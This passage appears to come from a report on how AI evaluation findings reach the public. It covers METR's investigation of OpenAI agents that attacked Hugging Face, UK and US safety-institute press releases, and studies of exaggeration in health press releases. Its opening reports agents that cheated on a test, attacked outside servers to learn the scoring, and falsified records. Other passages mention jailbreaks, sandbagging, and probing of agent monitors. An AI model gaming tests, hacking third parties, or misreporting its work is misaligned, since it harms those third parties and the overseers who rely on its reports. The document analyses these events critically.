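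Access also let METR and Redwood correct the usual explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. The transcripts showed that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

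*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reprinted the social media thread that summarized the report. The thread begins with the cheating and the message board, then tells the story of particular agents. Most of the limits come near the end, where the authors list the excluded topics and say they hadn't seen OpenAI's report. They also say they took no payment, but they don't mention the computing credits, the redaction right, OpenAI's comments on tone, or their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only the thread would know that OpenAI had limited the questions, but wouldn't know it had any influence on what the report said about them.

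The thread also makes a small mistake about the period OpenAI had set, giving it as July 7 to 13 when the agreed period began on June 26. Forlini gives the shorter period too. The mistake makes little practical difference because almost all the data came from July 7 or later, but it makes OpenAI look slightly more restrictive than it was. METR tries to be accurate in short pieces as well as long ones, and on this subject the thread is less accurate than the report.

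In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI called its investigation "thorough" and emphasized why the safeguards had failed and how it was preventing a repeat. Customers and regulators would most want to hear about those two subjects, and no outsider had verified OpenAI's account of them.

### Does this count as independent?

Much of the commentary was about what the investigators couldn't do. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists some of the questions people asked, including why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI hadn't stopped the test after discovering the message board.

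Some critics argued that nobody should call such a report independent. OpenAI set the limits, could remove text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. It could then take credit for accepting outside scrutiny while avoiding the most dangerous questions. One suggestion was that METR should have publicly refused these terms, which would have embarrassed OpenAI because it had already announced that the two would work together. Others wanted a law giving outside investigators the kind of access that government investigators have after a plane crash.

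The argument for accepting the company's terms is that refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The outside report added the agents' motives, their falsified records and much of their reasoning, and it stated which topics it didn't cover. It was also far more informative than it would have been if the work had stopped after two days. For anyone who reads the whole report, some access seems to have been better than none.

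The reply is weaker on tone, because telling readers about a limit helps only if they can work out how it affected the text, and here they can't. It is also weaker for the thread's readers, who never learned about the redaction right. The authors wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent," which is generous to a company that had just commented on their tone. They could have thanked OpenAI for its data and its researchers' time and let readers judge the precedent.

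METR's other work offers some evidence about whether it softens its conclusions to keep access. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't "adequately support" its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic still allowed two more such reviews that autumn. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood access again. According to METR, one employee from each group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR made public in October. Monitoring was one of the topics the August agreement had excluded. So a critical report doesn't necessarily end a relationship, although OpenAI could have invited them back because the August report was mild.

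### Two other arrangements

METR has also worked under terms that gave companies less influence over its wording. In October 2025 it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version, an internal review and written answers to its questions. METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

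Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified and recommended that Anthropic summarize some hidden information about how its models differed, which Anthropic did. This is a better safeguard than a general statement at the top of a report, because someone who has read the removed text explains why it could be left out.

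Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for leaks of confidential information, not approve the conclusions. Anthropic kept to that understanding, but a company might not keep to an informal one if the text were more critical of it.

The process still affected what the public saw. METR disclosed that an earlier version of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. Academic peer review works in much the same way, and it is good for accuracy, but readers see the company's corrected argument and only some of the original objections.

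The second arrangement produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

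This gave METR more control over its wording, but METR made concessions elsewhere. Any company could leave without the public finding out if it did so before approving its information. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Cutting such claims is good editing, but it could make a report too favorable if flattering claims are held to a looser standard.

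METR wrote in a footnote that the pilot wasn't designed to provide "robust accountability." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the same work "the most rigorous independent assessment" so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. The two descriptions could both be true, but they give very different impressions of the pilot.

| | Anthropic review, October 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 |
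|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full report, internal documents, written answers and some staff | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model |
| Redaction | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR judged the redactions | Each company could remove or anonymize its non-public information | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms |
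| Approval | Anthropic reviewed METR's text and changed nothing | No right to approve the public report, but a courtesy draft a week before | Four rounds of comments or redactions, some of which affected emphasis and tone |
| Disclosure | METR's opinion of the redactions and an account of the review | General statement on redactions, with a long footnote on concessions | General statement, notes at many redactions and a timeline of drafts |

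OpenAI had taken part in the May report, agreeing to be discussed in a public text it had no right to approve. A serious security incident involving an unreleased model probably made it more cautious in August. METR also had less time to bargain in August. It had negotiated the May agreements in advance, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy, but the August investigators started work on the day they reached their agreement.

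### What a writer or editor should settle first

A nonprofit's communications staff may not see a project like this until there is a draft to edit, and by then it is too late to change the terms. They should ask to read the agreement before anyone signs it.

Most importantly, the agreement should distinguish between removing secrets and rewriting sentences. As with a company's review of its own papers, a veto makes sense for secrets but not for wording. The agreement could let the company correct facts and redact specified kinds of information, and require it to send any other comments in writing. The authors could then publish a list of the suggestions they accepted. The list would be tedious to compile, but it would answer the strongest objection to the August report.

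The authors also need the right to mark every gap and to say when they disagree with a redaction. They should decide in advance what they will do if the company withdraws from the project or removes something essential from the report. A company that can leave silently has less reason to stay, so the nonprofit should at least try to keep the right to announce that a project has ended. If the company plans to publish its own account, the two sides should either exchange drafts or both keep them private.

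It helps to publish the ideal terms for an investigation before negotiating with the company. METR's July post listed the questions a thorough investigation should answer, so the August report could specify which ones were missing.

Editors may not be allowed to see the evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved can see information about unreleased models, and they refer to it by codename. An editor without clearance can't check whether an edited sentence is still true. The agreement should either name an editor who may read the evidence or leave time for a researcher to check every edit.

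Finally, the agreement should cover whether the company can review threads, press releases and interviews as well as the report, and whether a researcher may answer a reporter's question about a redaction. Short versions of the report should also include the terms. One post near the top of the August thread would have been enough: "OpenAI limited the dates and questions we could cover and could remove non-public information. We changed some wording after its comments. It paid us nothing but gave us about $400,000 in computing credits."

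## The UK and US safety institutes: communicating from inside a government

Like METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs AI companies to show it their newest models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to require this and relies on the companies' goodwill. Unlike METR, AISI is part of the government, so ministers announce some of its results, civil service rules limit what its staff can write, and an election can delay a publication. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, and its results can be released together with a cabinet member's opinion.

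### AISI's department and its jobs

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. AISI probably moved there too, since the two issued a joint press release in October. But when AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its website on November 30, the page's footer still listed AISI as part of DSIT. After a move like this, a press officer may have to work with a new press office and get every draft approved by new people.

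AISI's writing and engagement jobs mostly pay far less than the developers' communications jobs. AISI says its engagement officer earns £40,415, plus a pension contribution of £11,708. It offered £71,525 to £79,440 for a Head of AISI Insights, a Grade 6 post just below the senior civil service, whose teams write rapid reports on AI trends for the rest of government. AISI advertised a much wider range for its Technical Engagement Lead, £35,000 to £135,000, probably because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the salaries of technical staff. A press officer without technical skills is unlikely to get this allowance.

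Ordinary government communications jobs give some idea of what such a person would earn. The Northern Ireland Office advertised one at £42,914 to £46,182, two grades below the Insights job, that involved working closely with ministers and their political advisers. Many foreign science writers would also be ineligible. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff from almost anywhere, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

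### What the rules allow

The Government Communication Service, the professional body for British government press officers, requires official communication to be objective and explanatory, and to avoid anything that could look party political. Press officers may explain and promote ministers' decisions, but may not attack the opposition or campaign for the governing party.

A press release that quotes a minister also needs the minister's approval. Researchers and policy officials usually check the facts, the department's press office edits the text, and the minister's private office and special advisers review it before it goes to the minister. Special advisers are political appointees, so they aren't bound by the impartiality rule in the way press officers are. They can ask for changes, but they don't manage the civil servants who write the release.

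Before a general election, UK departments postpone most new announcements and publicity, though they still answer factual questions and deal with emergencies. In 2024 this period lasted almost six weeks, from May 25 to the vote on July 4. Narrower limits usually apply for about three weeks before local elections. AISI studies how voters use AI to learn about political issues. It would probably have to hold a finding on that subject until after the vote, even if voters could have used it, while a company or nonprofit could publish the same finding before the vote.

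The United States has no equivalent quiet period for the whole federal government. The Hatch Act bars federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, but cabinet members can describe their departments' work in much more political language than a British press officer could use.

### From test results to a press release

AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI mostly shared the results with officials and AI companies. It then decided that the public needed them too, and published a general summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government added a press release and a factsheet on December 18, 2025.

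AISI left a lot out of the report. To prevent misuse, it didn't describe the most dangerous test tasks in detail. It also combined many of its results and chose not to compare developers. Readers learn that testers got past the safeguards of some recent models with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while other models took specialists many hours, but not which models were which. Naming the weak models would help customers, but it would also help attackers, and AISI might lose the goodwill it depends on. AISI's stated reason for not comparing developers is that the report is about trends.

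The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, keeps several important caveats from the report. It says that every system remains vulnerable, and that the report is neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. But it states some of the findings more broadly than the report does.

AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. The press release describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations" and doesn't mention that the test was about biology. According to AISI, biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and safeguards in other areas improved much less. Someone who read only the press release could easily think that safeguards in general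 had become 40 times better.

The press release also claims that no model in AISI's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour." AISI itself claimed only that it had no evidence that models would copy themselves, or deliberately underperform on tests, without a prompt. It also warned that its methods for detecting deliberate underperformance might work less well as models improve. Its testers had found jailbreaks that got forbidden answers out of every system, which many people would call harmful behavior. A slightly longer sentence would have been accurate: "We found no model that tried to copy itself or hide its abilities unless we told it to."

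Another change, which looks more like haste than spin, made AI seem less capable. AISI wrote that a model had completed cybersecurity tasks that typically require over 10 years of experience, which became "up to 10 years" in the press release.

Other parts of the text serve the government's messaging. The factsheet, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), states that one reason for publishing is to highlight AISI's "world-leading technical work." The press release also calls AI central to the government's "mission of national renewal," which echoes the decade of national renewal Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto. The rules allow this because the promise became government policy when Labour won the election, but a reader may find it hard to tell government policy from party messaging.

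By October 2026 the messaging had changed. The previous December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had talked about unlocking AI's benefits for growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The press release said AISI was evaluating the latest models but gave no results, so Narayan's warning was a statement of policy rather than a report of new test results. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) observes that calls for regulation are growing louder. As they do, AISI's writers have to keep policy statements separate from test results.

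### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. The official announcement was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

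| Subject | Measured result | Wording of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | On eight benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.1 scored between 1 and 34 percentage points below the best US model | DeepSeek "lags behind the best U.S. reference models" |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, in simulations | "far more susceptible" |
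| Jailbreaks | The same model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | "far more susceptible" |
| Chinese government narratives | 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for US models | "four times as many" |

The capability scores come from a comparison that NIST published later, and the last row comes from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). The results support most of the announcement's wording, and the security gaps are large. The claim about cost is weaker because it refers to several models when the comparison used only one, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The percentages are more informative than "four times as many" because they show that all the models repeated these narratives in a small minority of answers.

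Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further in the announcement, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." The best US models did solve almost twice as many cybersecurity tasks as DeepSeek's. But on a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek's best model scored 89.0%, against 90.2% for the best US model. It also beat gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on six of the eight benchmarks. CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results showed nothing about French or Canadian ones.

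Lutnick's opinion rightly appeared in quotation marks, but the headline of Hansen (2025), *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags*, attributes his phrase to the evaluation itself.

### Did politics shape the result?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece." Hartford develops uncensored AI models and so has a stake in how governments treat open ones. Some of the objections fail. Hartford stresses that the evaluation found no hidden malicious code in DeepSeek's models, but the announcement doesn't allege any. Hartford also complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open.

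Other objections are better. CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American. Hartford also argues that the government blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which doesn't have to send data anywhere. The announcement doesn't explain this difference. The hijacking and jailbreak results could matter in both cases, but a business reading about national security risks would want to know which of those risks apply to it.

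Politics shaped the question. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence." Hansen points out that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. An institute can run every test properly and still give a one-sided picture if politicians decide which models it tests and for what.

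NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, is the best evidence in favor of CAISI's staff. It has a neutral title and no quotation from Lutnick. CAISI found that the new model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, but cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also defended private tests, which Hartford had criticized as impossible to verify. DeepSeek's model did better on the benchmarks the company chose to report than on CAISI's, some of which were unavailable to developers.

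AISI similarly found that, on cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another leading open model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. "Four to seven months behind" gives a buyer more information than "trailing far behind" and will be easier to correct when the gap changes.

This evidence suggests that CAISI's measurements were sound and that the worst exaggeration was Lutnick's, though it doesn't prove that the 2025 announcement was fair.

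### New names

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias or free speech. In June Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI and presented the change as a break with burdensome regulation.

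The UK institute has changed its wording more than its research. AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* describes an institute devoted to "advancing AI safety for the public interest." AISI's *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems* uses almost the same sentence, with "AI security" in place of "AI safety." The Trends Report still covers loss of control over AI, as well as a survey in which a third of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Few people would look for emotional use of AI under "security," so a writer now has to explain why the institute studies it.

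The American vocabulary changed more. Recent NIST notices describe a future in which people adopt AI "with confidence." They also praise "gold-standard" measurement, a phrase that echoes Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science." The international network of safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new terms describe measurement accurately, but an ordinary reader wouldn't learn from them that the measurements are partly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

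By October 2026 the American body had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers normally use it for AI far more capable than people, so a writer at the center now has to explain that the term in its name includes ordinary chatbots.

### The American center stops publishing

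According to the Miami Herald, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. By then it was already losing control of its public communications. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

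In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order created a classified process for testing advanced models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the pause also covered the kind of report that had shown businesses which models were easy to hijack.

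Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this argument in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible and cited the DeepSeek findings as an example of useful public work. The letter had no obvious effect. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

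Some work still reaches the public through companies. In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is better than not publishing the work, but it lets a company that sells services to AI developers control the announcement.

### Refusing to overstate a result

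Suppose a minister's office asks an AISI press officer to write that "AI safeguards are now 40 times stronger." The press officer can cite the Civil Service Code, which is part of British civil servants' terms of employment. The code requires them to be honest and objective and forbids them to knowingly mislead the public. The press officer can complain within the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. A writer at a company can usually rely only on the employer's policies and any support the researchers give.

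The code is less useful against misleading emphasis. Civil servants must also carry out ministers' lawful decisions, and a minister may decide to lead with the most encouraging result. A complaint about "roughly 40-fold improvement" would probably fail, because AISI did measure a difference of that size. The press officer would do better to suggest a replacement: "One model's safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times longer to defeat than those of a model released six months earlier."

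British whistleblowing law protects both civil servants and company employees, but mainly when they report crimes, dangers or breaches of legal duties. Reports of ordinary hype rarely qualify. Civil servants who disclose secret information also risk prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

American federal employees have a more specific protection on paper. In 2012, after disputes such as the one over NASA press officers toning down climate research, Congress protected staff who report the censorship of research or technical information. They must reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law or involves serious wrongdoing or danger. But the office that investigates retaliation is exposed to political pressure, and Trump fired its head in February 2025. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press about the center asked for anonymity to protect current staff, which suggests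 they didn't expect the law to be enough.

Most company employees in the United States can be fired for almost any reason, and those with equity may have a lot of money at stake. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not exaggerated headlines. But at a publicly traded company, the legal department may side with a writer who objects to false claims about a product, because those claims can mislead investors.

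None of these protections gives a writer the right to publish a result that a minister, the White House or an employer has withheld.

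## Health-science press offices: what controlled studies found

Most evidence about communications at AI organizations comes from single cases, often from people with a stake in them. The evidence on health-research communications is better. Since 2014, a group based mainly at Cardiff University has compared about 1,300 press releases with the papers they announced and the news stories that followed, and has tested what happens when press offices change the wording.

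### Papers, press releases and news

For the first study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They matched each release with its peer-reviewed paper and with any national press stories on the research, 668 stories in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if its claims went beyond the paper's, whether or not the paper was right.

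They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was in health advice, which they rated on four levels, from no advice to explicit advice to the public. The second was in causal claims, which they rated on a seven-level scale. On this scale, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk," which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk." They applied the scale only to observational studies, which can show that wine drinkers get more cancer but can rarely show that wine causes it. The third was presenting research on animals or cells as if it were about people.

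| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that went beyond the paper | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. About 81% of stories exaggerated when they followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim, compared with 18% of stories that followed other releases, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely in the first group. The odds ratio is much larger because odds are the number of stories that exaggerated divided by the number that didn't. The odds were 81/19, or about 4.3, in the first group and 18/82, or about 0.22, in the second, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 20. Saying that exaggerated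 releases "make exaggerated news 20 times more likely" would confuse odds with probability, and would also draw a causal claim from observational data.

At least part of the link is probably causal, because there is plenty of other evidence that journalists take much of their science news from press releases. But reporters may sometimes have misread a paper the same way the press officer did, without relying on the release.

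Sumner and colleagues held scientists, rather than press officers, responsible for most of the exaggeration, because scientists help draft most university releases and approve them before publication. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists said that their own releases had been exaggerated.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from leading journals, including Nature and The Lancet. Exaggeration was less common in these releases, at 21% for causal claims and 23% for advice, but exaggerated news again tended to follow exaggerated releases.

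*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study with university releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were almost identical, but the link between exaggerated advice in releases and in news disappeared. This may be due to how exaggerated advice was defined. For example, a release counted as exaggerated if a press officer added a warning not to eat too much chocolate that wasn't in the paper.

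The share of releases that presented animal research as human research also fell, from 36% to 21%. Researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that they sometimes left out any mention of animals to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. By 2014 most of the universities had publicly promised to mention animals in their releases. Bratton and colleagues think the promise probably explains the fall. If so, a specific rule that many employers adopt at once can change what press offices write.

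Outside health, Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* describes a doctoral project on plastic in the ocean. The project found that newspapers often copied large parts of university releases, including the quotations, without asking other scientists.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The 2014 study found no clear evidence that press officers need to exaggerate to get news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

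The three British studies contain eight such comparisons. Exaggerated releases got more coverage in seven of them, by 1 to 17 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the eighth, journal releases with exaggerated advice got significantly less coverage. Some releases appear in more than one comparison, so the eight results aren't independent. Bratton and colleagues summarize a Dutch study that found exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news as unexaggerated ones. Exaggeration may help a little, but it isn't necessary, since about half of the unexaggerated releases also made the news.

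All these studies compare different releases about different research, and press officers may exaggerate most when a finding is dull. One experiment avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories the trainees chose, and they cared more about the topic and the size of the audience. Trainees in an experiment may not behave like working editors, but this experiment is the most direct test of the question.

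### The randomized trial

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent in their health releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups:

- In 64 releases, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the evidence. Observational studies got cautious wording such as "may" or "is linked to," while experiments could keep direct causal claims.
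- In 79, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In 80, they suggested both.
- In the other 89, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink."

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. They accepted 41% of the headline changes, 60% of the changes to main claims and 59% of the added sentences. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release was in.

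They analyzed the results in two ways. The randomized comparison keeps every release in its original group, even if the press office rejected the suggestions. The as-treated comparison sorts releases by their published text, regardless of group.

| What the news contained | Randomized comparison: changes suggested / not suggested | As-treated comparison: release had this wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
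| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The as-treated differences are much larger but are weaker evidence about their cause. Press offices decided which wording to use, and those that chose careful wording may also have had clearer studies or worked with more careful reporters. Random assignment balances such differences across the groups, but the as-treated analysis sorts releases by their final wording, so its figures are observational, like those in the earlier studies.

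The only statistically significant difference between the randomized groups was the four-point improvement in headlines. Almost all of it came from the group that received both kinds of suggestion, but the trial was too small to show that the combination matters.

The randomized comparison was also a weak test, because many of the releases were already careful. Headlines matched in 76% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested wording changes and in 70% of the others, so the resulting news could hardly have differed much.

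The press offices may have improved before the trial started. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that causal overstatements fell from 28% of releases in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first Cardiff study came out. Publicity about that study may have contributed, but the rate in 2011 was only 19% by a similar measure, so 2014 may have been a bad year.

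For press officers, the trial's most useful finding is that the researchers' suggested changes had no clear effect on news coverage. In the randomized comparison, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. The figures were 53% with a suggested statement about cause and effect and 56% without one, a difference too small to mean much. In the as-treated comparison, which grouped releases by what they actually said, those with such a statement got more coverage (66% against 52%), perhaps because press officers took more care over studies they expected to be popular.

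The table also suggests that news stories are more likely to keep cautious wording when it is in the headline or main claim. When a release explained what the study could show about cause and effect, four out of five news stories left the explanation out. METR put the limits of its programming study in the title of its graph, which fits this evidence.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

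Writers may also leave out a caveat because they fear readers will trust the result less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Some readers saw only that number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

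The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the report's writers. The range reduced trust in the number about a fifth as much, which was not statistically significant, and did not affect trust in the writers. People's opinions on subjects such as climate change affected how much they trusted the numbers, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment, with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics, which found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

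For the invented office paper, in which a model hid mistakes in 7% of tasks, these experiments support writing "7%, with a likely range of 4% to 11%" rather than "about 7%, though this is uncertain." But a range covers only the uncertainty from a small sample. It doesn't show that the office was simulated or that the team tested one model. The experiments also used official statistics, and readers might react differently to a company that admits doubt about its own product.

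### Distortion by omission at NASA

The Cardiff method can assess only the content of press releases, so a press office that described every welcome finding accurately and never mentioned unwelcome ones would get a perfect score. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) describes a press office that came close to doing this.

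The inspector general's staff interviewed 59 witnesses and read more than 10,000 pages of documents. They concluded that NASA's headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave to the public from late 2004 to early 2006. The number of climate-related releases fell from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while the agency's total fell only from 734 to 681.

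NASA's press office canceled a release about the possible environmental effects of hydrogen fuel while the White House was promoting hydrogen cars. The California Institute of Technology, whose scientists had worked on the study, published its own release without NASA. The office also postponed a press conference on air pollution from October 2004 until after the presidential election. It changed the title "Cool Antarctica May Warm Rapidly this Century" to "Study Shows Potential for Antarctic Climate Change," which the scientist complained "said nothing." The new title was accurate, and a Cardiff coder would probably have rated it as suitably cautious.

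Some scientists and local press officers began to tone down their own drafts because they expected headquarters to do it anyway, and others gave up on releases.

The senior press officials, who were political appointees, denied suppressing anything and said that many drafts were badly written or too technical. Some evidence supported them. Scientists at headquarters had made some of the disputed edits, and one career press officer admitted that researchers sometimes exaggerated. The investigators still found the scientists' account more convincing, but they found no good evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered the changes. Because records were poor, they also couldn't determine who had made many of the edits or how long drafts had waited.

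NASA's scientists remained free to publish in journals and speak at conferences. In a separate audit, none of 287 authors reported suppression of their research. An organization can therefore truthfully say that it doesn't censor research while its press office keeps most of the public from hearing about it. An AI company could do the same by publishing an unwelcome result in a technical appendix without a blog post, thread or briefing.

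### Hype in AI research

No one seems to have done an equivalent of the Cardiff studies for AI companies' announcements yet. Recent work covers parts of the question, mostly by examining papers.

Some of the hype appears before a press officer gets involved. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted sensational words in the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, a much faster increase than in other sciences. However, a word count can't show whether a paper's results justified the language.

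Other studies compare claims with evidence. A model that beats all its rivals is usually called "state of the art." *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) analyzed ten public benchmarks and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked something the phrase implies. For example, its lead might be tiny or depend on a single dataset. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method claimed that it beat existing ones. In 86% of the image-classification papers, the chance that the claim was false exceeded 5%.

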